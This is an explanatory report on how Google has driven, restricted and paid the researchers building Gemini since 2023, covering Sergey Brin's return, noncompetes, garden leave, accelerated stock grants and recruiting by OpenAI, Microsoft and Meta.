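# Working hours, noncompete agreements and staff retention at Google in the race to build Gemini

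## Who builds Gemini, and how an employer can keep and drive its researchers

Gemini is Google's main family of artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the name also covers the program that builds them. Google began the program in the spring of 2023, a few months after its rival OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and Google's managers came to fear for their search business. Since then Google has urged the people who build Gemini to work longer hours, limited where some of them may work after they leave, and paid others large sums to stay. Some of these practices have more ordinary explanations than race pressure, meaning pressure to work or release faster because a rival might get ahead, though outsiders often read them as signs of it.

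Gemini models handle several kinds of material, such as text and images, and people use them through a chatbot and Google's other products. Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google releases the models in numbered generations. The fourth began on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, which went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) on the news site Axios. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the unit that builds Gemini, then presented Google's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) on 28 October and a cheaper one for coding and analysis in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November. Google announced all three within seven weeks and aimed them at the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given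 time, where its main competitors are OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The merger of April 2023

Google DeepMind builds Gemini. Google formed it on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind with the Brain team of Google Research, the company's older research division in California. DeepMind was a London laboratory that opened in 2010 and that Google bought in 2014. Its best-known systems were AlphaGo, which beat the strongest human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Research had invented the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. People inside Google had typically seen DeepMind as a place for ideas without a direct use in products, Alba and Love (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*.

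Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, put DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis in charge of the new unit. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Dean's first project would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini.

Both leaders gave speed as a reason for the merger. Pichai expected that one team with Google's computing resources behind it would "significantly accelerate" progress. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff they needed to work "with greater speed" and to simplify how they made decisions. Neither named a competitor. Alba and Love described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind, and recalled that the rush to answer OpenAI had left some workers demoralized. The merger came five months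 after ChatGPT, which supports their interpretation. But Google had some reason to merge its two large AI laboratories even without a competitor, because they drew on the same pool of computers.

The merger also put staff who had joined DeepMind to do open-ended science in a unit with products to ship, and some resented this regardless of their hours. Google kept adding to the unit. A year after the merger, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced a further consolidation of its model-building teams. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Hassabis oversaw about 5,600 employees by September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Part of that growth came from transfers, including the team behind the Gemini chatbot. Not all of these employees build Gemini, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page also lists separate models for video, music and robots.

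### London and California

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, Computer Weekly reported. Its *Careers* page lists ten locations, starting with London and the San Francisco Bay Area. *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, put 56 percent of the staff in North America in March 2026 and 26 percent, or 1,026 people, in Northern Europe. The second figure is consistent with the size of the London staff that trade unions sought to represent that spring. Fortune (2026) reported that their bid would have covered around 1,000 people.

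The split matters first because California voids nearly all contract terms that stop people from joining a competitor, while English courts enforce some of them. Researchers doing the same work on the same model can therefore face quite different obstacles to leaving.

The formal employer can also be hard to identify. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the original British company, still files accounts, but its directors explain in the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 that other Alphabet companies directly employ its whole workforce. The unions therefore sent their request for recognition to Google UK.

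In August 2026 Hassabis, who works in London, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Fortune). Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's head office in Mountain View, California, within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini had moved there too, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). So the people Google can most easily hold by contract now work thousands of miles from the person who directs Gemini.

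### Why a few researchers are worth so much

Zeki Data, a British firm that studies the market for technical staff, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies in August 2026. Nolan (2026) explained in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, a report on the firm's data, that relatively few researchers and engineers have the experience to train and improve frontier models. Their work can determine how fast a laboratory's models improve and whether its research ends up in products.

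Experience is scarce even though the field publishes so much. Google's researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper that anyone could read, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on the idea. But papers and code do not give a rival judgment about which ideas to pursue or practice in running enormous experiments, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Much of what researchers learn from large training runs was never written down, and because each run ties up many expensive chips for a long time, somebody who has seen several go wrong can spare a laboratory a costly mistake.

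Hiring one or two sought-after researchers can also help a company recruit others, and losing one can lead more to leave. When such a researcher moves to a competitor, the former employer's work slows and the competitor's speeds up. This helps explain why Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring in Noam Shazeer, a coauthor of the Transformer paper, and part of the team from his startup, Character.AI. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026.

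### Hours, restrictions and pay

An employer that depends on its researchers can push them to work more, make it harder for them to take their knowledge to a competitor, or make it expensive for them to leave. Google has done all three at various times since its cofounder Sergey Brin returned to hands-on work on AI.

Asking researchers to work longer hours is the cheapest option, at least at first, because they are salaried and earn no overtime. It can become expensive later if tired researchers make mistakes or quit. The request is also hard to enforce on people who could find another job within days.

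Restrictions and pay depend on the details of contracts, and five terms recur. The examples are invented.

- Notice period: the time between resigning and the end of employment. A researcher with three months' notice who resigns on 1 March remains an employee until the end of May.
- Garden leave: time when a departing employee is on full pay but does no work and may not join another employer. If the company sends the same researcher home on 1 March, the salary continues until the end of May and a new job can start in June.
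- Noncompete: a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. With a six-month noncompete on top, the researcher could teach at a university from June but could not join OpenAI until December.
- Vesting: the schedule on which granted stock becomes the employee's own. Someone with $400,000 of stock that vests evenly over four years, and who leaves after two, keeps $200,000 and normally loses the rest.
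- Off-cycle grant: stock that a company awards outside its yearly pay round, often to keep someone from leaving. A company that sets pay every January might grant an engineer another $1 million in June, a week after a rival's offer.

Garden leave and a noncompete both keep a researcher away from competitors, but garden leave applies during employment and a noncompete applies after it ends. In the example they add up to nine months. Google announced three models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a researcher who spends nine months away returns with knowledge that has lost some of its value. The delay may be worth a salary to the employer, but it can do lasting harm to the researcher's career.

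Stock gives employees a reason to stay only while some of it is unvested, so companies keep making new grants. A competitor can remove that incentive by replacing whatever a recruit would give up. Google is at a disadvantage because its shares are already publicly traded, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could offer pre-IPO shares that might rise much further, as Axios pointed out.

None of these terms is specific to AI. Notice periods and vesting schedules were routine long before ChatGPT, and a firm with valuable secrets may want noncompetes even when it is well ahead of its competitors. Their presence in a Google contract is therefore poor evidence of race pressure, but a change in them is better evidence, such as a restriction that grows longer as competitors start to recruit or a burst of grants soon after a rival's offers.

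### How good the evidence is

Google publishes little about how long its researchers work, what their contracts forbid or what it pays them. Outsiders rely on leaked memos, unnamed staff, company statements and counts that data firms make from public information such as online profiles.

A leaked memo, if genuine, is the best evidence of what management wanted, because it records a manager's own words to staff on a known date. It cannot show that anyone obeyed, or that staff had worked less before. One powerful person's memo may not be company policy, and the public usually sees only the passages a reporter chose to print. Notes that Google publishes, like the one from Hassabis in 2023, call for more caution about motives, because the writer knew competitors and investors would read them.

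Current and former employees can describe what memos leave out, including why people think they are working so hard. In August 2026, three current employees and one former employee spoke to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One engineer reported having worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people push themselves "because it is a race". Hardly any other kind of source offers such direct testimony about race pressure, but this comes from one person in a unit of several thousand. Unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and colleagues who agree with each other may be repeating the same office talk.

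Company statements are most reliable on formal matters such as titles, dates and reporting lines, where a false claim would soon come out, and less reliable on morale and motive. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The engineers' claim and the statement about where Hassabis will work could both be true, since he can stay in London while someone in California makes the decisions about Gemini. Google responded to the reports of burnout by pointing to researchers who had publicly expressed excitement about their work, but neither those researchers nor Nolan's sources are a random sample.

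Audited accounts are more reliable evidence, but they leave most of the relevant questions open. Staff and related costs at DeepMind Technologies rose 22 percent, from £826 million in 2023 to £1,012 million in 2024. The directors gave no headcount, so the accounts don't show how much of the rise came from higher pay and how much from more staff. The directors also listed retaining talent among the company's principal risks, as many companies that depend on skilled staff would.

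Counts from public information cover far more people than a reporter could interview and can reveal a trend, but their absolute numbers are less reliable. For the third quarter of 2025, Revelio Labs estimated that DeepMind had 3,419 employees, while The Information reported about 5,600. Perhaps many people in teams that Google moved into DeepMind still listed their employer as "Google". Revelio Labs also reported yearly growth of 2.5 percent, although its own figures showed that the workforce had grown by a third. Zeki Data left out managers and executives, and its method may also miss some people in the research and engineering roles it counted.

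One of Zeki's measures is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired for each person who leaves. It can fall because more people quit or because the company hires fewer, and it doesn't show why either happened. A researcher who has resigned but is on paid garden leave may also go on listing Google as an employer for months, so the departure can appear in a count based on profiles long after the researcher decided to leave.

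## From late 2022 to 2024: Sergey Brin returns to hands-on work

Sergey Brin founded Google with Larry Page in 1998 and became president of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2015. On 3 December 2019 the founders announced that they would step away from daily business. Pichai, who already ran Google, also took over Alphabet, according to Fortune's *Google and Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai on managing a tech giant's growing pains* (2020). Brin kept his shares and his board seat.

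Six years later he told an audience at Stanford University that retiring had been "the worst decision". He had planned to sit in cafés and study physics, but the pandemic began about a month after he left and the cafés closed. He felt himself "spiraling" and thought he was losing his sharpness. In the same talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that when a few employees returned to the office after some months, he began to join them occasionally, and then spent more and more time on what became Gemini.

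Brin gave no date for those first visits. Fortune (2026) put them in 2023, but "a number of months" into the pandemic would mean 2020 or 2021. If the earlier date is right, he began returning before ChatGPT came out, mostly because retirement didn't suit him, and ChatGPT's release then turned his occasional visits into regular work. All the work that reporters documented came after that release.

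### The alarm over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google earns much of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could replace some of those searches. According to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, a Business Insider summary of New York Times reporting, Pichai held meetings about AI strategy in December and called on Page and Brin for help. The Times also reported that management had declared a "code red". Its sources included two unnamed people who lacked permission to discuss the plans, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin For AI Fight* (2023). D. Sivakumar, a former research director at Google, spoke under his own name and described "a moment of significant vulnerability" for the company.

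"I did not issue a code red," Pichai told the hosts of the Times podcast Hard Fork in March 2023. He then described an exciting turning point and an effort to pull the company's resources together, which was close to what the Times had reported. He said that he had followed OpenAI's models for years and knew how good its team was, but that the public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT had surprised him. He also disliked people calling the situation a race.

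Hard Fork co-host Casey Newton, a journalist, said in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023) that he had heard many employees' bonuses and promotions suddenly depended on goals related to AI. He gave no source, but if he was right, the alarm had reached ordinary staff within four months. Google also cut 12,000 jobs that January, so employees had other reasons to worry about their performance.

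Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. *The A.I. wars heat up* (Bove, 2023), an article in Fortune, presented Bard as the company's answer to OpenAI. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and Pichai compared it to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race with more powerful cars. Google had first shown LaMDA in 2021, so it had the technology for a chatbot well before ChatGPT but had chosen not to release one.

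### What Brin did at Google

On 24 January 2023 Brin asked for access to the data used to train LaMDA. Forbes, citing screenshots and unnamed sources, reported that this was apparently his first such request in years, according to Business Insider's *Sergey Brin appears to make first request in years to access Google code* (2023). The request was a changelist, which Google's engineers use to propose changes to shared code. It changed two lines of a configuration file to add his username, according to the Forbes excerpt in Slashdot's *Back At Google Again*.

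The news attracted attention because Brin had filed the request. He played it down in May 2025, when the hosts of the All-In podcast asked him about it. He thought he had needed to add himself to get access to some things, and he had made a few other minor changes, according to the transcript published by Singju Post (2025). Anyone who wants to run even basic experiments at Google has to add themselves in the same way. The request is good evidence that Brin wanted to work with the models himself, which a board member advising on strategy would not have needed to do.

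The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 July 2023 that Brin had been coming to the Mountain View offices three or four days a week in recent months to work with the researchers building Gemini, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (2023). The team was only a few months old, so he was there almost from the start. He discussed "loss curves" with the researchers, according to unnamed sources in a Journal excerpt in Slashdot's *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (2023). A loss curve is a graph of a model's errors as training proceeds. Researchers watch it because a curve that flattens too early or suddenly jumps can mean that an expensive run is going wrong. Brin also convened weekly discussions of new AI research and intervened in personnel matters, including hiring sought-after researchers.

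Google DeepMind published its first technical report on Gemini on 6 December 2023 and listed Brin as a "core contributor", according to Business Insider's *Google confirms that its cofounder Sergey Brin played a key role* (2023). The credit is weak evidence of how much he contributed, because Google DeepMind credited a very long list of people and a team might well be generous to a founder of the company.

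Brin describes his own work modestly. In March 2024 he told an audience at AGI House, a mansion near San Francisco where AI founders live and hold events, that he wrote only "little bits and pieces that make me feel connected". According to the transcript *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*, he mostly debugged or tried to understand how a model worked, and sometimes he had a chatbot write the code because he was rusty. That September he said at a conference that he was at Google "pretty much every day". In May 2025 he said that about a year earlier he had been close to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. More recently he had turned to post-training, which shapes the model's behavior afterwards and includes teaching it to reason before it answers. He ran what he called "little baby experiments", partly for fun.

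Brin's later remarks partly support most of what the anonymous sources said in 2023. He confirmed the access request, the frequent office days and the technical work. The account of his role in hiring that year relies more heavily on the Journal's unnamed sources.

### No executive title and a quarter of the votes

Brin has not held an executive post since 2019. He is one of Alphabet's ten directors and sits with Page and Pichai on the board's executive committee. Alphabet also counts him as an employee and pays him a salary of $1 a year. In May 2025 he said he felt privileged to be able to look closely at every part of the company without "any real executive responsibilities".

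Brin's shares give him much more power than his position does. Alphabet has three classes of stock: Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. In April 2026 Brin held about 359 million Class B shares and 25.3 percent of all votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The same table lists the investment company BlackRock with about 357 million Class A shares but only 2.5 percent of the votes.

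Page held another 27.4 percent, which gave the two founders a combined 52.7 percent. Shareholders elect the directors every year, and the directors oversee the chief executive. Page and Brin can therefore decide who sits on the board if they vote together, but Brin can't do so alone.

A researcher can turn down a colleague's suggestion, or put it off until after the next model, more easily than one from Brin, whose votes could help replace the board that oversees the chief executive. This is true even if he makes the suggestion casually and never mentions his votes. Two stories he told in May 2025 illustrate this.

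In the first, Brin discovered that an internal web page listed Gemini among the tools that Google's employees were not allowed to use for writing code. He had "a big fight" with the people responsible, then went to a manager, who supported him. Google eventually dropped the rule, but Brin thought it took a shockingly long time. Even a founder with a quarter of the votes evidently couldn't remove a rule he thought absurd on his own, though an ordinary engineer with the same complaint might not have got it removed at all.

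In the second story, Brin asked an AI tool who in a work chat deserved a promotion, and it picked a young engineer he had hardly noticed. He spoke to her manager, who agreed that she had been working very hard. The manager may have thought so all along, but it would have taken some nerve to tell Brin he was wrong. Brin believed that she was promoted. Engineers who hear such a story learn that he may notice how hard they work.

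Brin can also help teams get resources. Hassabis said in early 2026 that Brin's return has "been fantastic", and Fortune said Brin helped secure resources for training large models. Reuters later reported, from a single unnamed source, that he used his "implicit power" as cofounder to steer resources toward particular research areas. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) covers the events of that year. Chips are scarce at Google, so a team that wants more has good reason to keep Brin interested in its work.

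### Why he came back

Brin first publicly explained his return in August 2023, when he took questions at a hackathon at AGI House. He said he had never seen a time as revolutionary in computer science and "didn't want to miss out". He added that he didn't need the income and didn't get paid, according to Heath's *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*, which draws on an attendee's recording. He gave much the same explanation in September 2024, saying that AI had been close to a footnote in the curriculum when he was a graduate student in the 1990s and could now do something new every month.

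In May 2025, Brin said he had already started going to the office a little when he met an OpenAI employee named Dan at a party. Dan asked what Brin was doing with himself at the greatest moment in the history of computer science, and Brin decided that Dan was right. He spoke most fully about regretting his retirement at Stanford that December, when he said that staying retired would have been "a big mistake" and that he valued having a technical and creative outlet.

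Brin has reason to say he came back because he loves the science, since that sounds better to recruits and investors than coming back because Google was losing. But his account includes embarrassing details about his state of mind, and he has also acknowledged Google's failures. In All-In's *In conversation with Sergey Brin* (2024), a transcript of the September interview, he said that Google had been "too timid" to release its language models and was well behind when ChatGPT launched. At Stanford he added that the company had invested too little after its researchers published the Transformer paper, and had been too scared to offer a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things.

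As a result, Brin wanted Google to take more risks. The interviewer in September 2024 had heard that engineers once showed Brin an AI system that could write code and said they were keeping it out of Gemini in case it made mistakes, and that Brin told them they should release it. Brin didn't remember the details but said he wasn't surprised. He thought Google had to accept some embarrassments. It had already suffered one that February, when Gemini's image generator produced racially diverse Nazis and Google paused the feature. Fortune (2024) reported that Brin said a few days later, "We definitely messed up," and blamed a lack of thorough testing. He concluded that Google should warn people about errors and release its models anyway, which is also what a company trying to catch up would do.

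In the same interview, Brin was asked whether people made too much of the race between AI companies. He said that competition was helpful and that AI would create plenty of value for everyone. He also said that Google had just spent a couple of weeks in first place on a public leaderboard and that "we definitely pay attention." He sounded more openly competitive at Google's developer conference in May 2025, where, according to VentureBeat, he declared that Google would build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work.

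The dates fit the competitive motive best. Brin left the daily business in 2019, two years after the Transformer paper, and his documented work began within two months of ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT also showed how far the technology had come, and Brin, a bored computer scientist who was also an owner of Google, could easily have been both thrilled and alarmed. The competitive motive explains why Pichai wanted the founders' help in December 2022. It explains less well why Brin, with a fortune of over $100 billion, spent his days on loss curves and small experiments when he could have just attended board meetings.

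By 2025 Brin was recommending that other computer scientists return to work too. "Anybody who's a computer scientist should not be retired right now," he said at the developer conference, in an interview published by Kantrowitz (2025), *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. He joked there that his job was to "torture people like Demis", according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin* (2025), and said he spent most of his time with the people working on Gemini's main text models. Brin worked because he enjoyed it and could stop whenever he liked, while the employees to whom he had recommended 60-hour weeks three months earlier generally had salaries to earn and unvested stock.

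## From 2024 to 2025: retention pay as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta recruit

For some researchers, the unvested stock was worth millions of dollars. Google had given them special grants after OpenAI began to recruit the people building Gemini. In late 2023, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI offered senior AI researchers at Google $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in stock, and specifically pursued those working on Gemini. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that could value the company at more than $80 billion, perhaps three times its previous valuation. This made the stock more attractive because recruits could see colleagues turning it into cash. Google was also recruiting from OpenAI, partly by offering higher salaries.

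### Special stock for Gemini researchers

On 16 January 2024, The Information reported that Google had given selected DeepMind researchers restricted stock, which employees can't sell until it vests. Benzinga's *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab* (2024) relayed the report to investors that afternoon. The grants were worth up to millions of dollars per person. One of The Information's unnamed sources said that DeepMind's leaders were increasingly using a little-known compensation program to compete with OpenAI's offers.

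The stock grants went to people who worked on Gemini and vested in one year instead of the usual four, according to *Google takes on OpenAI's high pay offers for AI talent* in the newsletter Ben's Bites. The grants came on top of salary and bonuses. Google was making a major round of staff cuts at the same time.

The grants are fairly good evidence of pressure from the race, because they followed a rival's offers within months and went to people working on Google's competing model. But Google seems to have had the program already, and AI researchers were expensive long before ChatGPT. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staffing costs came to about $345,000 per employee sometime before 2017, and it puts top pay in the field at up to $500,000 by 2017. Scarcity explains why such people were already well paid, but not why Google suddenly paid some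 of them millions more on a one-year schedule.

### Brin's calls and lunches

In March 2024 The Information reported that Brin had also personally phoned an employee who planned to leave for OpenAI. The employee stayed after the call, some promises and a raise, according to Business Insider's *Sergey Brin personally called a Google employee* (2024). The source was a longtime AI researcher who described the employee as a friend, so the story is second-hand. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, repeated the story from the same report, so its article is not independent support.

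In a 2025 Reuters article republished by Gulf Times, Noam Brown, a researcher known for his work on reasoning in AI, described looking for a new job in 2023. He had lunch with Brin and played poker at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before joining OpenAI. His account supports the Wall Street Journal's report that Brin was helping to hire sought-after researchers that year.

Other companies' leaders also made personal appeals. Elon Musk called candidates for his company xAI, two people told Reuters, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly sent personal emails to DeepMind researchers in early 2024. Brin's call is therefore weak evidence that Google was unusually desperate. But it probably had more influence on someone already at Google, who knew that Brin could help a team get chips. The employee who stayed also got a raise, so the story doesn't show whether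 the call or the money mattered more.

### Packages of $20 million a year

Reuters gave the fullest account of Google's pay in the same 2025 article. Unnamed sources said Google DeepMind had offered top researchers packages worth $20 million a year. They said it had also made off-cycle grants specifically to AI researchers and cut the vesting period on some stock from four years to three. Google declined to comment. Reuters didn't report how many people received such an offer or how many accepted.

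A $20 million package was about 37 times the average annual pay of top engineers at large technology companies, who earned $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in stock, according to Comprehensive.io, a firm that tracks pay. Reuters' sources estimated that the most sought-after group had between a few dozen and about a thousand researchers across all companies, so most of the people who worked on Gemini could not expect anything close to $20 million.

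OpenAI's top researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year. To keep a few who were considering joining a startup founded by its former chief scientist, OpenAI offered them $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in additional stock. Some had to stay only one year to receive the whole bonus.

A hypothetical grant shows what Google gained and lost by shortening the vesting period. Suppose a researcher receives $12 million of stock that vests in equal parts at the end of each year, and the share price doesn't change.

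| | Vesting over four years | Vesting over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stock that vests each year | $3 million | $4 million |
| Lost by leaving after one year | $9 million | $8 million |
| Lost by leaving after two years | $6 million | $4 million |
| Lost by leaving after three years | $3 million | Nothing |

The shorter schedule raises yearly pay by a third without increasing the grant, which helps Google match a rival's annual pay. But the researcher always has less unvested pay to forfeit by leaving, and has none after three years unless Google makes another grant. On a one-year schedule like the one reported in 2024, the whole $12 million would vest after twelve months, and the researcher could then leave with all of it.

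An employer might accept this if it mainly needed to keep a team together for the next model or two. Researchers may also prefer to be paid quickly. Some worry they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of developing new models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Stock that vests in four years is less appealing to someone who expects to be in less demand by then.

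The off-cycle grants suggest more urgency than the size of the packages does, because Google didn't wait for its yearly pay round.

### Microsoft recruits from its chief's old laboratory

Microsoft's consumer AI division became a major competitor for DeepMind's staff in 2025. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, had cofounded DeepMind with Hassabis and left Google in 2022. According to *Microsoft's AI boss just raided Google* (Dyos, 2025), by February 2025 he had hired Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos, two scientists who led work on a Google tool that turns text into a podcast.

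In July, an unnamed source told CNBC that Microsoft had hired about two dozen DeepMind employees in recent months (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Poaches Google’s DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot*). Amar Subramanya, a vice president of engineering for the Gemini chatbot, announced his move to Microsoft that week after 16 years at Google. Adam Sadovsky, a senior director at DeepMind who had been at Google for nearly 18 years, had left for Microsoft in June, according to Quartz. Both had worked at Google for far longer than a usual vesting period.

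Microsoft's shares were already publicly traded, so these moves can't be explained by the hope of a large gain from a stock market listing. Current and former DeepMind employees later told Nolan that Microsoft and Meta had recruited with cash-heavy offers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft AI Chief Raids Google’s Talent Pool* pointed instead to a startup-like culture. Subramanya called Microsoft's culture "low ego and ambitious" in a LinkedIn post about his first week, which NDTV quoted. New executives rarely criticize their employer in their first week, so the post is weak evidence of why he left. Suleyman had also worked at DeepMind, which presumably helped him decide whom to recruit.

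The hires happened even though DeepMind used noncompetes, as Windows Central noted. Such terms could only delay a move.

### Meta's summer campaign

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, formed a new AI unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Zuckerberg began recruiting for it himself. Reported offers reached amounts that had previously been unheard of for researchers, but people at Meta disputed many of them. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the conflicting claims:

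- Wired reported packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. A Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that such statements were false.
- Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that some offers had reached $100 million, but as total compensation.
- Wired also reported, without naming a source, that $100 million was the total for the first year of some larger deals.
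- Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, would receive $200 million over several years.

How Meta's offers compare with Google's depends on whether the $100 million was a signing bonus or total compensation over four years. A signing bonus of that size would equal five years of Google's reported top package, while the same sum over four years would be $25 million a year, not much more than Google was reportedly offering. Altman had an interest in making Meta's offers sound extravagant, and Bosworth was speaking to employees who might have wondered why they earned so much less. MacLellan (2025) reports in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer* that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million, so Bosworth's account didn't settle the question.

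Meta's stock grants often depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest, which made it harder for employees to leave with their money. Google, meanwhile, was shortening some of its vesting schedules, so its employees could leave with their stock sooner.

Google lost relatively few people in Meta's first round of hiring. By the time the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, Meta had recruited at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI. Those from Google included Jack Rae, a technical lead for pre-training, Johan Schalkwyk, a speech recognition specialist, and Pei Sun, a Gemini researcher. Rae's departure probably hurt Gemini the most, because few people have experience with large training runs.

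### Hassabis on recruiting from behind

In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis about Meta's salaries. Hassabis said that "Meta right now are not at the frontier" and that its strategy was probably rational because it was behind and needed to do something. He thought that people who truly believed in the mission of AGI mostly wanted to work at the frontier to influence how the technology developed. He added that "there's more important things than just money" but that employers had to pay market rates, which kept rising. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he also recalled going without pay for a couple of years while starting DeepMind, and said that interns now earned as much as DeepMind had raised in its first funding round.

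By his reasoning, Google also acted rationally when it gave Gemini researchers stock that vested in one year, because it was behind OpenAI at the time. In the month of the interview, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for licenses and leading staff from the coding startup Windsurf, after OpenAI's plan to buy the company collapsed, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive, a cofounder and a small group of their colleagues joined Hassabis's unit.

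Hassabis had a good reason to play down money in public, since Meta was trying to recruit his staff. But if the best researchers want to be at the frontier, as he argued, falling behind would make Google less attractive to them just when it needed them most, and it might have to pay more to make up for that.

### Google's pay after Meta's offers

One DeepMind engineer told Nolan in August 2026 that Google had improved pay while Meta was making aggressive offers. The engineer also described more recent retention and equity bonuses, which were large but went only to some staff. By then, Gemini had again fallen behind its competitors, and several well-known researchers had left that summer. The timing again suggests that Google was reacting to rivals, although this unnamed engineer is the only source for both rounds.

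Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, described a special class of Google stock options that vested on an accelerated schedule. The Information had instead described restricted stock, which keeps some value as long as the shares do. Options let employees buy shares at a set price and become worthless if the market price stays below it. The two reports may concern different grants, or one reporter may have used the wrong term. Kahn attributed the practice to offers from companies such as Meta, but The Information had reported accelerated grants more than a year before Meta formed its new laboratory.

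As in January 2024, Google was paying some employees to stay while trying to reduce its staff elsewhere. In November 2026 it extended its voluntary buyouts, which pay people to resign, to Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, according to *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries* (Mion, 2026). Alphabet was looking for savings because of its heavy spending on AI. *Google expands its voluntary exit program to employees in five countries* (Weisberg, 2026), published in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that the offers in Switzerland went up to 12 months' salary and that the AI and cloud divisions were apparently not included.

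### Whether money keeps people

Google's stock has a clear advantage over shares in a private company because employees can sell it as soon as it vests. Its disadvantage is that Google is already so large. Alphabet was worth more than $4 trillion in June 2026, according to a Business Insider analysis that Ifeng Technology's *Why has Google suddenly lost several AI experts* (2026) summarized in Chinese. The Information's *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* reported that OpenAI's valuation had risen from less than $20 billion to $260 billion in four years. To match that increase, which is at least thirteenfold, Alphabet would have to be worth $52 trillion.

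Suppose a researcher can choose between $12 million of Google stock and $4 million of shares in a private laboratory. If Google's share price rises by half, its grant will be worth $18 million. To match that, the laboratory's shares would have to rise to four and a half times their value. OpenAI's growth might suggest that an even larger rise is possible, but the shares could also become worthless. When a company issues new shares to investors, its valuation also rises faster than its share price. And someone who joins shortly before a listing will have missed most of the earlier growth.

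Private shares can also explain why some researchers turned down Meta. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told MacLellan that many of them already owned part of a younger company and thought their stake might eventually be worth more than the offer. Others told Agrawal that they cared more about the company's mission, and he believed them. Sohail reports in *Meta Continues To Poach AI Talent From Competitors With Lucrative Paydays* that Benjamin Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, also said colleagues had turned down Meta because of the mission, though Mann had a reason to promote Anthropic and his colleagues owned shares in it.

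Brown's choice is better evidence that pay isn't all that matters. He told Reuters that OpenAI "was actually financially not the best option that I had" and that he joined because it would commit people and computing power to the work that excited him. OpenAI's later growth may still have made his choice the more profitable one.

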